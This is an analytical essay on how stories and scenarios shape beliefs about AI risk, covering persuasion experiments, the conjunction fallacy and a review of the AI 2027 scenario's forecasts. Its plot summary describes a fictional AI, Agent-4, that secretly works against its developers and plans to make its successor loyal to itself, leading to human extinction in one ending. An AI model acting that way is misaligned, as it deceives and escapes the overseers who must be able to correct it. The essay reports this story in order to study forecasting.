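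Fiction may also change beliefs that researchers did not expect it to change. *It's the End of the World and They Know It (2018)* reports three experiments on dystopian fiction in general, not fiction about AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but, contrary to conventional wisdom, did not reduce their trust in politics. A study that measured only trust would have found no effect.

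### Do written warnings persuade experts?

Unlike a film, which has to entertain, an essay about AI risk can argue openly for a conclusion. Field tested four short texts in his survey of AI experts, giving each expert one at random.

- An extract by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarised the case for worrying about AI that does not share human aims.
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" warned about technology more broadly.
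- An extract from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a vivid scenario set in the near future.
- A WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction, and served as a baseline.

Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that people overstate catastrophic risks. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but no more than chance could explain. Aschenbrenner's scenario had much the same effect as the WIRED article. Field suggests that the experts held coherent worldviews that a short text could not easily change.

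That may be true, but the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Of the 111 experts, 87 continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. The reading also took less than five minutes, and an expert who has thought about AI for years has little reason to change position after so short a reading, even if the argument is good.

Some comments suggest that a dramatic style can put experts off. One respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another compared the reading's extrapolation to Kurzweil's habit of extending Moore's law until computers match the brain. Readers rated Russell's extract the most convincing of the four. The differences in ratings were small and the remarks were few, but they are a reason to doubt that the most vivid warning is always the most persuasive.

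### A "doomsday" packet for the public

Members of the public changed their views more than Field's experts did. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' views of it. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of 815 who had passed a reading test. The human terms made little or no difference to most answers.

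To check that reading could change anyone's views at all, the researchers gave 97 of these people a different kind of text, a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. One article compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards the readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe.

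Hou and colleagues measured the evidence for these changes with Bayes factors. A factor of ten in favour of a change means the data are ten times as probable if people's views changed as if they did not. The factor in favour of a change was about 147,000 for views on AI's effect on society and 37 for views on safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, and it favoured no change by a factor of seven for views on whether AI will replace human workers.

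The packet therefore changed people's general opinion of AI more clearly than their expectations about particular events. This is slightly surprising, since the articles were about catastrophe and convinced readers might be expected to worry about losing control. The result may be partly due to the surveys, which used different questions about control before and after the reading, making a real change harder to see.

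The questions about safety testing also differed, so some of the apparent fall in confidence may come from the new questions. The result for AI's overall effect on society is more reliable because it rests on a single question. Even there, the analysis compared the readers with their own earlier answers, not with people who had read the neutral texts. It shows that a strong warning can change opinions within an hour, but not how much of the change came from these particular articles rather than from spending an hour thinking about AI.

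### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for another 35. He also took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

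Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose between seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time, and six gave a lower one.

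| How much they knew about the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most and gained the most confidence in their answers. None of the self-described experts became more worried, and two became less worried, although two people are too few to establish a trend. Newcomers and experts had started with similar estimates, so in this group, unlike in Field's survey, people who knew the arguments were not more worried before the event. Newcomers were the most worried by the end of the evening.

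The survey had no control group, so its results cannot separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of sitting in a room full of worried people. Some attendees may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The two people who reported the results had also run the event. The audience had chosen to come, and its average estimate before the talk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked a similar question. A sceptical audience might have reacted very differently.

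If social pressure had produced the whole change, it should have affected people at every level of knowledge, not just newcomers, unless newcomers are also more sensitive to pressure. Some newcomers were probably hearing the arguments properly for the first time and found them convincing. This is only weak evidence that their new estimates were better than their old ones, because beginners haven't yet heard the best replies, and a good speaker can persuade them of something true or false.

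### How long do the effects last?

Most of these studies measured people's views again within minutes or hours. Field measured them right after the reading, Hou and colleagues in the same session, and Kestin and Soares on the same evening. Someone who leaves a lecture worried may feel less worried after a normal week at work, or may buy the book and become more worried.

Only Appel and colleagues followed up with participants more than a day later. About two weeks after the film, students who had watched *Robot and Frank* still had a clearer idea of robots, by 0.97 points compared with 1.00 on the day. There was still no significant difference in willingness to use one. None of these experiments shows a lasting change in what people thought would happen.

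The effect of a single reading or film is also a poor guide to the effect of decades of them. A hundred similar articles over five years may change a person's estimate a great deal, even if one article changes it too little to measure. Or the first few may cause nearly all of the change, as the difference between newcomers and experts at Harvard suggests. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and record what they read and watched.

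### Why concern is hard to trace to stories

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When the pollster YouGov put the same sentence to 1,001 US voters that July, 70% agreed. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. At the Harvard book event in March 2026, 93% of the matched sample agreed before the talk started.

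Those figures come from different groups in different years, so they do not form a trend. But they suggest that films do not explain most of the concern, because the undergraduates had presumably grown up with at least as many stories about dangerous AI as the average voter and were much less likely to agree. The voters may have been responding to the statement itself, which had been in the news two months earlier with famous scientists' names attached.

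Since then people have gained a lot of first-hand experience with AI. By 2026 a person may use a chatbot at work every day, read news about real accidents and misuse, and hear the heads of AI companies announce a singularity. All three have become more common over the same few years. Researchers can use surveys to ask people whether they are worried and why, but people are not very good at remembering where a belief came from.

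The two rounds of interviews in Budapest offer some evidence of how using AI affects fiction's influence on expectations. In 2021 and 2022 many students had never used anything more advanced than a voice assistant such as Siri, and films were often their main source of ideas. By 2024 and 2025 many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Students in the first round often assumed that machines could not match human creativity. By the second round that assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried about artists.

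For some students, a chatbot's fluent conversation made the films seem less far-fetched, while others thought that using one showed how exaggerated the films were. The two rounds involved different students, and much else had changed between them, so even this comparison cannot isolate the effect of using AI.

*The Terminator* has not changed since it came out in 1984, so it cannot by itself explain why people are more worried in one year than in another. It could still affect how they interpret new events. If an AI system is reported to have ignored an instruction, a reader who thinks of a software fault may be much less alarmed than one who thinks of a machine with a will of its own. An experiment could test this fairly easily by showing some people a film like *The Terminator* and others an unrelated film, then giving everyone the same news story a few weeks later.

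## Why can a detailed story seem likelier than it is?

Adding a detail to a story about the future can lower the chance that the whole story comes true, but can't raise it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the United States and China sign an AI treaty next year. The chance that a serious accident happens and they sign a treaty can't be higher than 20%, because they sign a treaty every time both events happen. Yet many people would find the version with the accident easier to believe, because the accident gives the diplomats a reason to act. Psychologists call it the "conjunction fallacy" when people judge a combination of events likelier than one of those events alone.

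### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the chance of an outcome in 1983, while others estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause. A separate test on 245 Canadian undergraduates used the same design. The table gives geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers don't dominate.

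| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |

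The forecasters who read about Poland gave the more specific event more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave the general one.

No individual forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. Someone who had never thought of an invasion of Poland might sensibly have raised their estimate after reading the longer version. On that reading, the first group lacked imagination, and the extra detail would have helped them.

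This is a fair objection to the Istanbul test, but people make the same mistake when they see both options. Tversky and Kahneman asked physicians to rank, by likelihood, the symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lung. The options included partial paralysis, which is unusual in such patients, and partial paralysis with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across several problems of this kind, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination above the unusual symptom alone.

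Statistical training helps when the comparison is obvious. In the best-known problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about discrimination as a student, and rated how likely she was to be a bank teller and to be a feminist bank teller. About 82% of undergraduates rated the feminist bank teller as likelier, but only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did. Readers of a scenario rarely see such an obvious comparison, because writers don't usually put the bare outcome next to the story and ask which is more probable.

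Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a cause or motive to an event tends to make it seem likelier if the addition explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself, and is not the first thing that comes to mind. Thriller writers look for much the same qualities in a plot. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applied the finding to futurists, who might write very plausible, detailed future histories without noticing that each detail is a further claim. *AI 2027* contains many such details, including how many months one fictional company is ahead of another.

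### Ten likely steps

Suppose a story about AI has ten steps, and each is 90% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. Few readers would object to any single step, but the probability of the whole story is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If each step is 95% likely, the probability is about 60%, and if each is 80% likely, it is about 11%. People who disagree slightly about each step can therefore disagree widely about the whole story.

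Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic by estimating the chance of each step from today's position and then multiplying, which can make almost any future look extremely unlikely. The figure for each step has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, which is hard to imagine properly. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of automating most programming by some date and a 50% chance of automating most AI research by then. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but if the second nearly always comes with the first, the chance of both is close to 50%.

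Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge probabilities by building scenarios tend to favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps and underestimate outcomes that can happen in many ways, each unlikely on its own. A company's plan to build a safe superintelligence succeeds only if all ten steps work, and that sequence makes a good story. Failure is harder to tell as a story because it can happen at any step, but its probability is 65% in the example where each step has a 90% chance of working.

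### Imagining an outcome and getting absorbed in a story

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even when the story has no unnecessary details. Before the US presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that the people who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than the other group did, though neither group had learned anything new about the campaign. The usual explanation is that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily it comes to mind.

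This effect has limits. The students in Budapest could easily picture a robot uprising, but most still thought it unlikely. Carter and Ford were in a close race, so people had little reason to resist a small change in their expectations either way. Being easy to imagine probably does less to make an event seem likely when people already have strong reasons to doubt it.

Absorption in a story may also make readers less critical. In experiments that Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published in 2000, students read about a psychiatric patient who murders a young girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers afterward held beliefs closer to those the story implied, such as how common such violence is. When Green and Brock asked students to mark passages that seemed false, the more absorbed readers marked fewer. Labeling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

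Green and Brock mostly measured how absorbed people were instead of controlling it, so they can't rule out that people who already agreed with the story became absorbed more easily. Still, their result about labels matters for scenarios, because a note on the first page saying "this is not a prediction" may influence readers' beliefs much less than the forty pages that follow.

### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

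Consultants have long sold scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence. A manager who is sure that sales will grow imagines several ways they might collapse, which should make the manager less sure. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried the method on political experts and described the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The economist Bryan Caplan recounts them in *Mind Wide Open*.

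Tetlock asked the experts to imagine futures for Japan's economy and for Canada, including ways Canada might break up. They imagined Quebec leaving, the eastern provinces staying with Ontario, and Alberta considering joining the United States. Before the exercise, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average. Each future seemed more likely once they had pictured it, but they didn't lower their estimates for the others enough to compensate.

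Detailed scenarios most misled the experts who usually forecast best. Tetlock called experts with one big theory "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas and criticised their own views "foxes". In a review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that foxes generally forecast more accurately, but that scenario exercises inflated the probabilities they assigned more than those of hedgehogs. The effect was also larger for specialists than for people outside their field, for scenarios of change than of continuity, and for stories with more detail. According to Caplan, foxes who specialised in the topic were the worst affected. Foxes' openness to new ideas seems to have hurt them here, because they took each new possibility seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed the strange ones.

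Scaling the numbers back to 100% doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada holds together and 10% for each of three ways it could break up. After imagining the three break-ups, she raises them to 29%, 29% and 30% but leaves the 70% unchanged. Her total is now 158%, and if she scales everything down in proportion, her estimate that Canada holds together falls to 44%, although she has learned nothing new about Canada. LeCompte writes that when Tetlock pointed out their errors, foxes moved towards the relative probabilities from the exercise, while hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts.

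The exercises seem to have made the forecasts less accurate, because people raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. But this result partly depends on the cases chosen. Canada stayed together, so anything that made experts expect a break-up would have lowered their accuracy. AI has changed faster than many people expected, so imagining change might have improved some forecasts about it. However, a set of probabilities that adds up to 158% is wrong whatever happens.

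### One path among many

A detailed story can be unlikely even when its ending is likely. The chance that influenza reaches a town this winter through one particular schoolteacher is tiny, but the chance that it reaches the town at all is close to 100%. A scenario is likewise one of very many possible paths, and many of the others may have the same ending. Critics who show that a detailed scenario is improbable have therefore shown very little about how likely its ending is.

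Suppose three independent ten-step stories lead to the same outcome, and each has a 35% chance of coming true. The outcome fails to happen only if all three stories fail, so its probability is a little over 72%. The outcome is therefore likely even though each story is probably false.

This calculation depends heavily on the three stories being independent. If they share their first five steps, the probability of the ending drops to about 55%, because a failure in any shared step rules out all three. Many stories about AI do share early steps, such as AI learning to do most AI research. Three scenarios by people who hold the same view of that step support their common ending much less than three independent scenarios would.

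Institutions that publish several scenarios usually choose them for their usefulness, so readers can't work out an ending's probability by counting the scenarios that include it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with nine yes-or-no questions about advanced AI, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. These have 512 possible combinations of answers. Its researchers threw out combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten scenarios, which they describe as "not predictive". They left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, not because they thought such futures unlikely. That choice is reasonable for planning, but it makes the future look more dangerous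 than the researchers themselves expect.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), builds five scenarios from six major uncertainties. The scenarios overlap, and the real future is supposed to contain elements of each, so it makes no sense to assign them probabilities that add up to 100%. They also assume that the government takes no action, because officials will use them to compare possible actions. Reading them as forecasts would therefore mean assuming that the government won't act on the report.

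Planners who rely on only one scenario are also more likely to fall into anchoring, according to Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020). Anchoring is when a person's first estimate becomes the basis for all later ones. For example, a minister who has read that a crisis will come in 2027 may discuss whether it will be 2026 or 2029 instead, without ever considering 2045.

### Does writing out the steps expose mistakes?

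The best argument for detail is that a vague proposal can avoid the conjunction problem by leaving out steps that still have to happen. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, recommends testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each government and company is acting in its own interests. If nobody can write such a story, the policy probably has a serious problem.

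The team gives several examples. Supporters of "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI may discover that they have no idea who would run the project. Anyone who plans to retrain office workers for manual jobs has to say how long those jobs will last once AI researchers turn to robotics. Someone who wants the United States to win a race with China has to decide what the country would do with a one-year lead. Laws that make AI companies liable for harm might prevent some risky products, but they would do little in a story where a company uses a dangerous system only internally and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

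The authors also caught a mistake of their own while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. They realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet, so they added a crash programme to develop it. The discovery changed which policies they considered most urgent. Such discoveries are a real benefit, since a campaigner can call for a treaty for years without asking how inspectors would enforce it.

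But a writer can easily invent a programme in a story, and the new programme is another step that has to succeed. The revised plan is more coherent than the original but has more ways to fail, and readers are likely to notice the coherence first.

AI Futures Project acknowledges most of these dangers. A scenario does not show which parts its authors are sure of, and it would be awkward to write that the United States takes over its AI companies "with 38% probability". Writing so much may also make authors more confident while they are still confused about parts they skipped. The team says anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk, and it wants policies that also work in other plausible worlds. It treats a good scenario as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint in a construction bid, which does not guarantee that the builder deserves the job.

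In the comments, one reader argued that leaders do not always follow their country's interests, so a story in which they all do may be unrealistic. An author replied that asking about those interests is still a useful check, because a plan that works only if a major government acts against its interests needs a reason why it would. Another reader pointed out that every scenario assumes, often implicitly, that certain people have the authority to stop a project or enforce an agreement. That assumption may be the weakest step in the story, and adding detail elsewhere will not reveal it to a writer who takes it for granted.

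A third exchange shows how easily readers mistake a scenario for a forecast. A sceptical engineer accused an *AI 2027* co-author from the AI Futures Project of telling everyone that a year or two remained. The co-author replied that the team had always spread its probabilities over several years and that its median dates fell after 2027. The engineer answered that he was far from the only person who had taken the year as a confident prediction.

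### Do scenarios improve forecasts?

Companies adopted scenario planning because Shell had famously used it to respond well to the 1973 oil crisis. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000 companies reported using the method. Yet when Phadnis et al. (2017) searched extensively for evidence of its effect on how managers think, they found only three earlier experiments, all on students.

One of those experimenters, Paul Schoemaker, reported in 1993 that students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building scenarios. This helps people whose ranges were too narrow, a very common fault, but would make a well-calibrated person worse calibrated. Phadnis et al. ran experiments with experienced professionals who were judging long-term investments. Using several scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall, but it did make them more likely to prefer flexible investments.

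In 2019 Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal reported that giving people optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could worsen their forecasts of product demand and the production decisions based on them.

Some managers use a related technique called prospective hindsight, in which they imagine that a project has already failed and then explain why. A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people produced more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain. Business writers often claim, based on this study, that the technique makes people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for future outcomes, but the study did not test whether the reasons were correct. A longer list of possible failures may still help people prepare a project, even if it contains many mistakes.

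The strongest evidence on accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to come up with new futures and consider more possibilities. The probability course taught them to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

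Both courses improved accuracy over the first year, and the probability course improved it more. For people working alone, the average Brier score in the first week of a question was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2. These gains are small, but each course lasts less than an hour.

This seems to contradict Tetlock's earlier result, but in the scenario course, Mellers and colleagues, who included Tetlock, also warned people not to predict too much change and not to let the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100%. Tetlock's experts had made both mistakes about Canada. The tournament therefore suggests that imagining more futures can help people who also check their probabilities, but it can't show whether imagining futures or the warnings produced the improvement.

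### Stories for questions, probabilities for answers

Planners and forecasters have traditionally worked apart. Wicke et al. (2019), in *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis*, note that intelligence analysts learn one set of techniques for generating scenarios and another for making forecasts. Many scenario planners believe the future is too open for probabilities and that people can only judge whether a story is plausible. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, consider the method critical for strategists in a time of radical uncertainty. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, makes a similar case for applying the method to AI, because neither expertise nor forecasting methods have produced reliable predictions about AI.

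Forecasting has serious weaknesses when events are rare and important. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviews expert judgment, statistical models and prediction markets, and finds fundamental problems with all of them. It also finds scenario planning problematic for such events. The weakness of forecasts is a reason to prepare for several futures, but it doesn't make the most vivid one more likely.

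Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, propose combining the two modes. *Integrated strategic forecasting*, which summarises a paper by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, recommends something similar. Writers use scenarios to find paths that officials had not considered, then a crowd of forecasters estimates which are more likely. For a story about an AI race, forecasters might estimate the probability that a government takes control of an AI company by a given date. If the story's early steps happen on time, officials can take the later ones more seriously.

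The experiments support using scenarios to find overlooked possibilities and to choose plans that work in several futures, but not judging how likely an outcome is by how convincing its story feels. Very little of this evidence concerns AI. The tournament questions were about world politics and stayed open for an average of 102 days, whereas many disputes about AI concern events years away. Probability training also relies on counting similar past events, and there are no past superintelligences to count. Probability training might therefore have a smaller advantage over scenario training on the most important questions about AI.

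## How accurate has the AI 2027 scenario been?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* went online in April 2025 and is a detailed story about AI with enough dates and numbers for readers to check its predictions. Four people wrote its content: Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI; Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme; Thomas Larsen; and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style. They drew on trend lines, tabletop exercises, Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They said they aimed to predict accurately, not to recommend anything.

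### The plot and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. The last column of the table shows how much faster its algorithms improve than they would without AI's help. A value of 1.5 means the company makes a week and a half of progress every week.

| When | What happens | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
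| Mid 2025 | AI agents go on sale, but they are unreliable and few people use them | |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 for its own research | 1.5 |
| Mid 2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research | |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 trains continuously and almost matches top research engineers | 3 |
| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal Agent-2 | |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 writes code better than any human | 4 |
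| June 2027 | Most of the company's researchers can no longer contribute much | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research | 50 |

AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to extra computing power. A figure of 10 in the table therefore means that AI as a whole improves about five times as fast.

In September 2027 the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Its training rewarded success far more than honesty, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival two months behind. In the "race" ending the committee keeps using it, and by 2035 humanity is gone, replaced by bioengineered creatures that sit in offices and approve of whatever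 the AIs do. In the "slowdown" ending the committee cuts off the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, and humans stay in control. The authors wrote the race ending first because they found it most plausible. They added the other to show how things could go better from roughly the same starting point.

### Why 2027 was not the authors' middle estimate

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that 2027 was their most likely year (the mode) for AGI to arrive. Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers wrongly reported that the authors were confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

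Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of 2029 is only 45%.

The gap comes largely from possible delays. In a reply to early critics, the AI Futures Project gave the example of three events, each with a 30% chance: a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest. Because each is unlikely, a story that always follows the most likely next step would include none of them. But if the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 66%. A scenario written this way will therefore tend to move faster than its writers expect events to.

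Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when he began the first draft in January 2024. It moved to 2028 in February 2025, and by then it was too late to rewrite the story, according to a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. The newspapers' mistake was easy to make because the title includes a year and the medians were in a footnote. The team added a clearer note to the website in November 2025.

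### The model and the physicist

To support the date, the authors published two models of when an AI would outperform the best human programmers. Both relied on "time horizons", which the evaluation group METR measures. If an AI can complete 80% of tasks that take a skilled human an hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour. The simpler model extended the trend in time horizons until AI could handle long enough projects. The authors preferred the other model, which started from a test of research engineering and added time for the differences between the test and real work.

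The most thorough critique is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal (2025). It objected most strongly to a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40% of their probability. On this curve, the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times never add up to more than 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever the starting point. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a median of 2035.

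titotal also found that the code for the preferred model never used the test scores that the write-up discussed at length, because the forecasters had entered their own estimates instead. A widely shared graph of the scenario's predictions had not come from either model. And two different curves fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well, although one implied infinite time horizons by 2030 and the other implied horizons of a few months.

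In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the AI 2027 team admitted several errors and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing the problems they had raised and a few others moved one version of the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered its probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The team defended the steep curve by arguing that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. They also argued that combining a flawed model with intuition is better than using intuition alone.

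The argument about infinite horizons is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has already begun or that 10% is the right figure. The corrections matter less to the scenario than they might seem to, because Kokotajlo had settled on 2027 before these models existed. The graphs therefore led readers to think the date depended more on calculation than it did.

### How the authors marked their own work

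*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the actual pace of change with the pace the scenario predicted. It scores each numerical prediction, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario was published, and the scenario had a company reaching $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so the pace was roughly a third of what was predicted.

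The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75% in July 2026, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

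Dividing the scenario's waiting time for an event by the pace of progress gives a revised date. In the scenario, the superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months (23 ÷ 0.65), until March 2028. At 75%, it would take about 31 months, until November 2027. The scenario puts superintelligence in December 2027, which would move to about May 2029 at the slower pace and November 2028 at the faster one. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates than this division gives, because they thought computing power and research staff would grow more slowly.

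This arithmetic gives every delay equal weight, but the plot depends on AI speeding up AI research, so a shortfall there should matter much more than a low company valuation. The blog Second Thoughts noted that this speed-up was only 17% of what the authors had predicted, by their own estimate. It argued that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue, which is harder to dismiss, had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

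### Can forecasters grade themselves fairly?

People who grade their own predictions can choose measures that favour them. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and result, which lets others check their grading. They also emphasised a less flattering average, which grouped the predictions into categories. Counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator.

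They had more room to be generous when grading predictions made in words. For example, AI 2027 predicted that programming agents would take instructions through workplace chat services such as Slack and Teams. They did not find especially heavy use of this kind in 2025, but still judged the spirit of the prediction correct because people were giving agents more independence. That is a fair reading, though a sceptic might have marked the prediction half wrong.

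Other people's assessments have been favourable too. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* judged reality to be only about a month behind the scenario, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) found that the scenario had done well on agents, which were excellent at programming and research but disappointing as consumer products. The main weakness remains that nobody agreed beforehand on how to weight the predictions, and the 65% figure depends heavily on that choice.

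### Later, then earlier

AI 2027's forecast dates have changed several times, and its milestone names have also changed. The dates below come from the race ending.

| Milestone | What it means | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does any programming task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply | March 2027 |
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming | Not used |
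| Superhuman AI researcher | Does for all the mental work of AI research what a superhuman coder does for programming | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better at AI research than the best human | November 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | Not used |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is much better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 |

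The AI 2027 team's later forecasts use "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The team has also redefined the superhuman AI researcher milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Comparing the Automated Coder date in one update with the AGI date in another can make a forecast appear to have moved by years when nobody has changed their mind.

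| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The January figures followed a new model that the team released in December 2025. Several newspapers then compared 2027, previously the most likely year, with the new model's default result. They presented that result as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings. Starting from 2027 also exaggerated Kokotajlo's change of mind, since his median at publication had been 2028.

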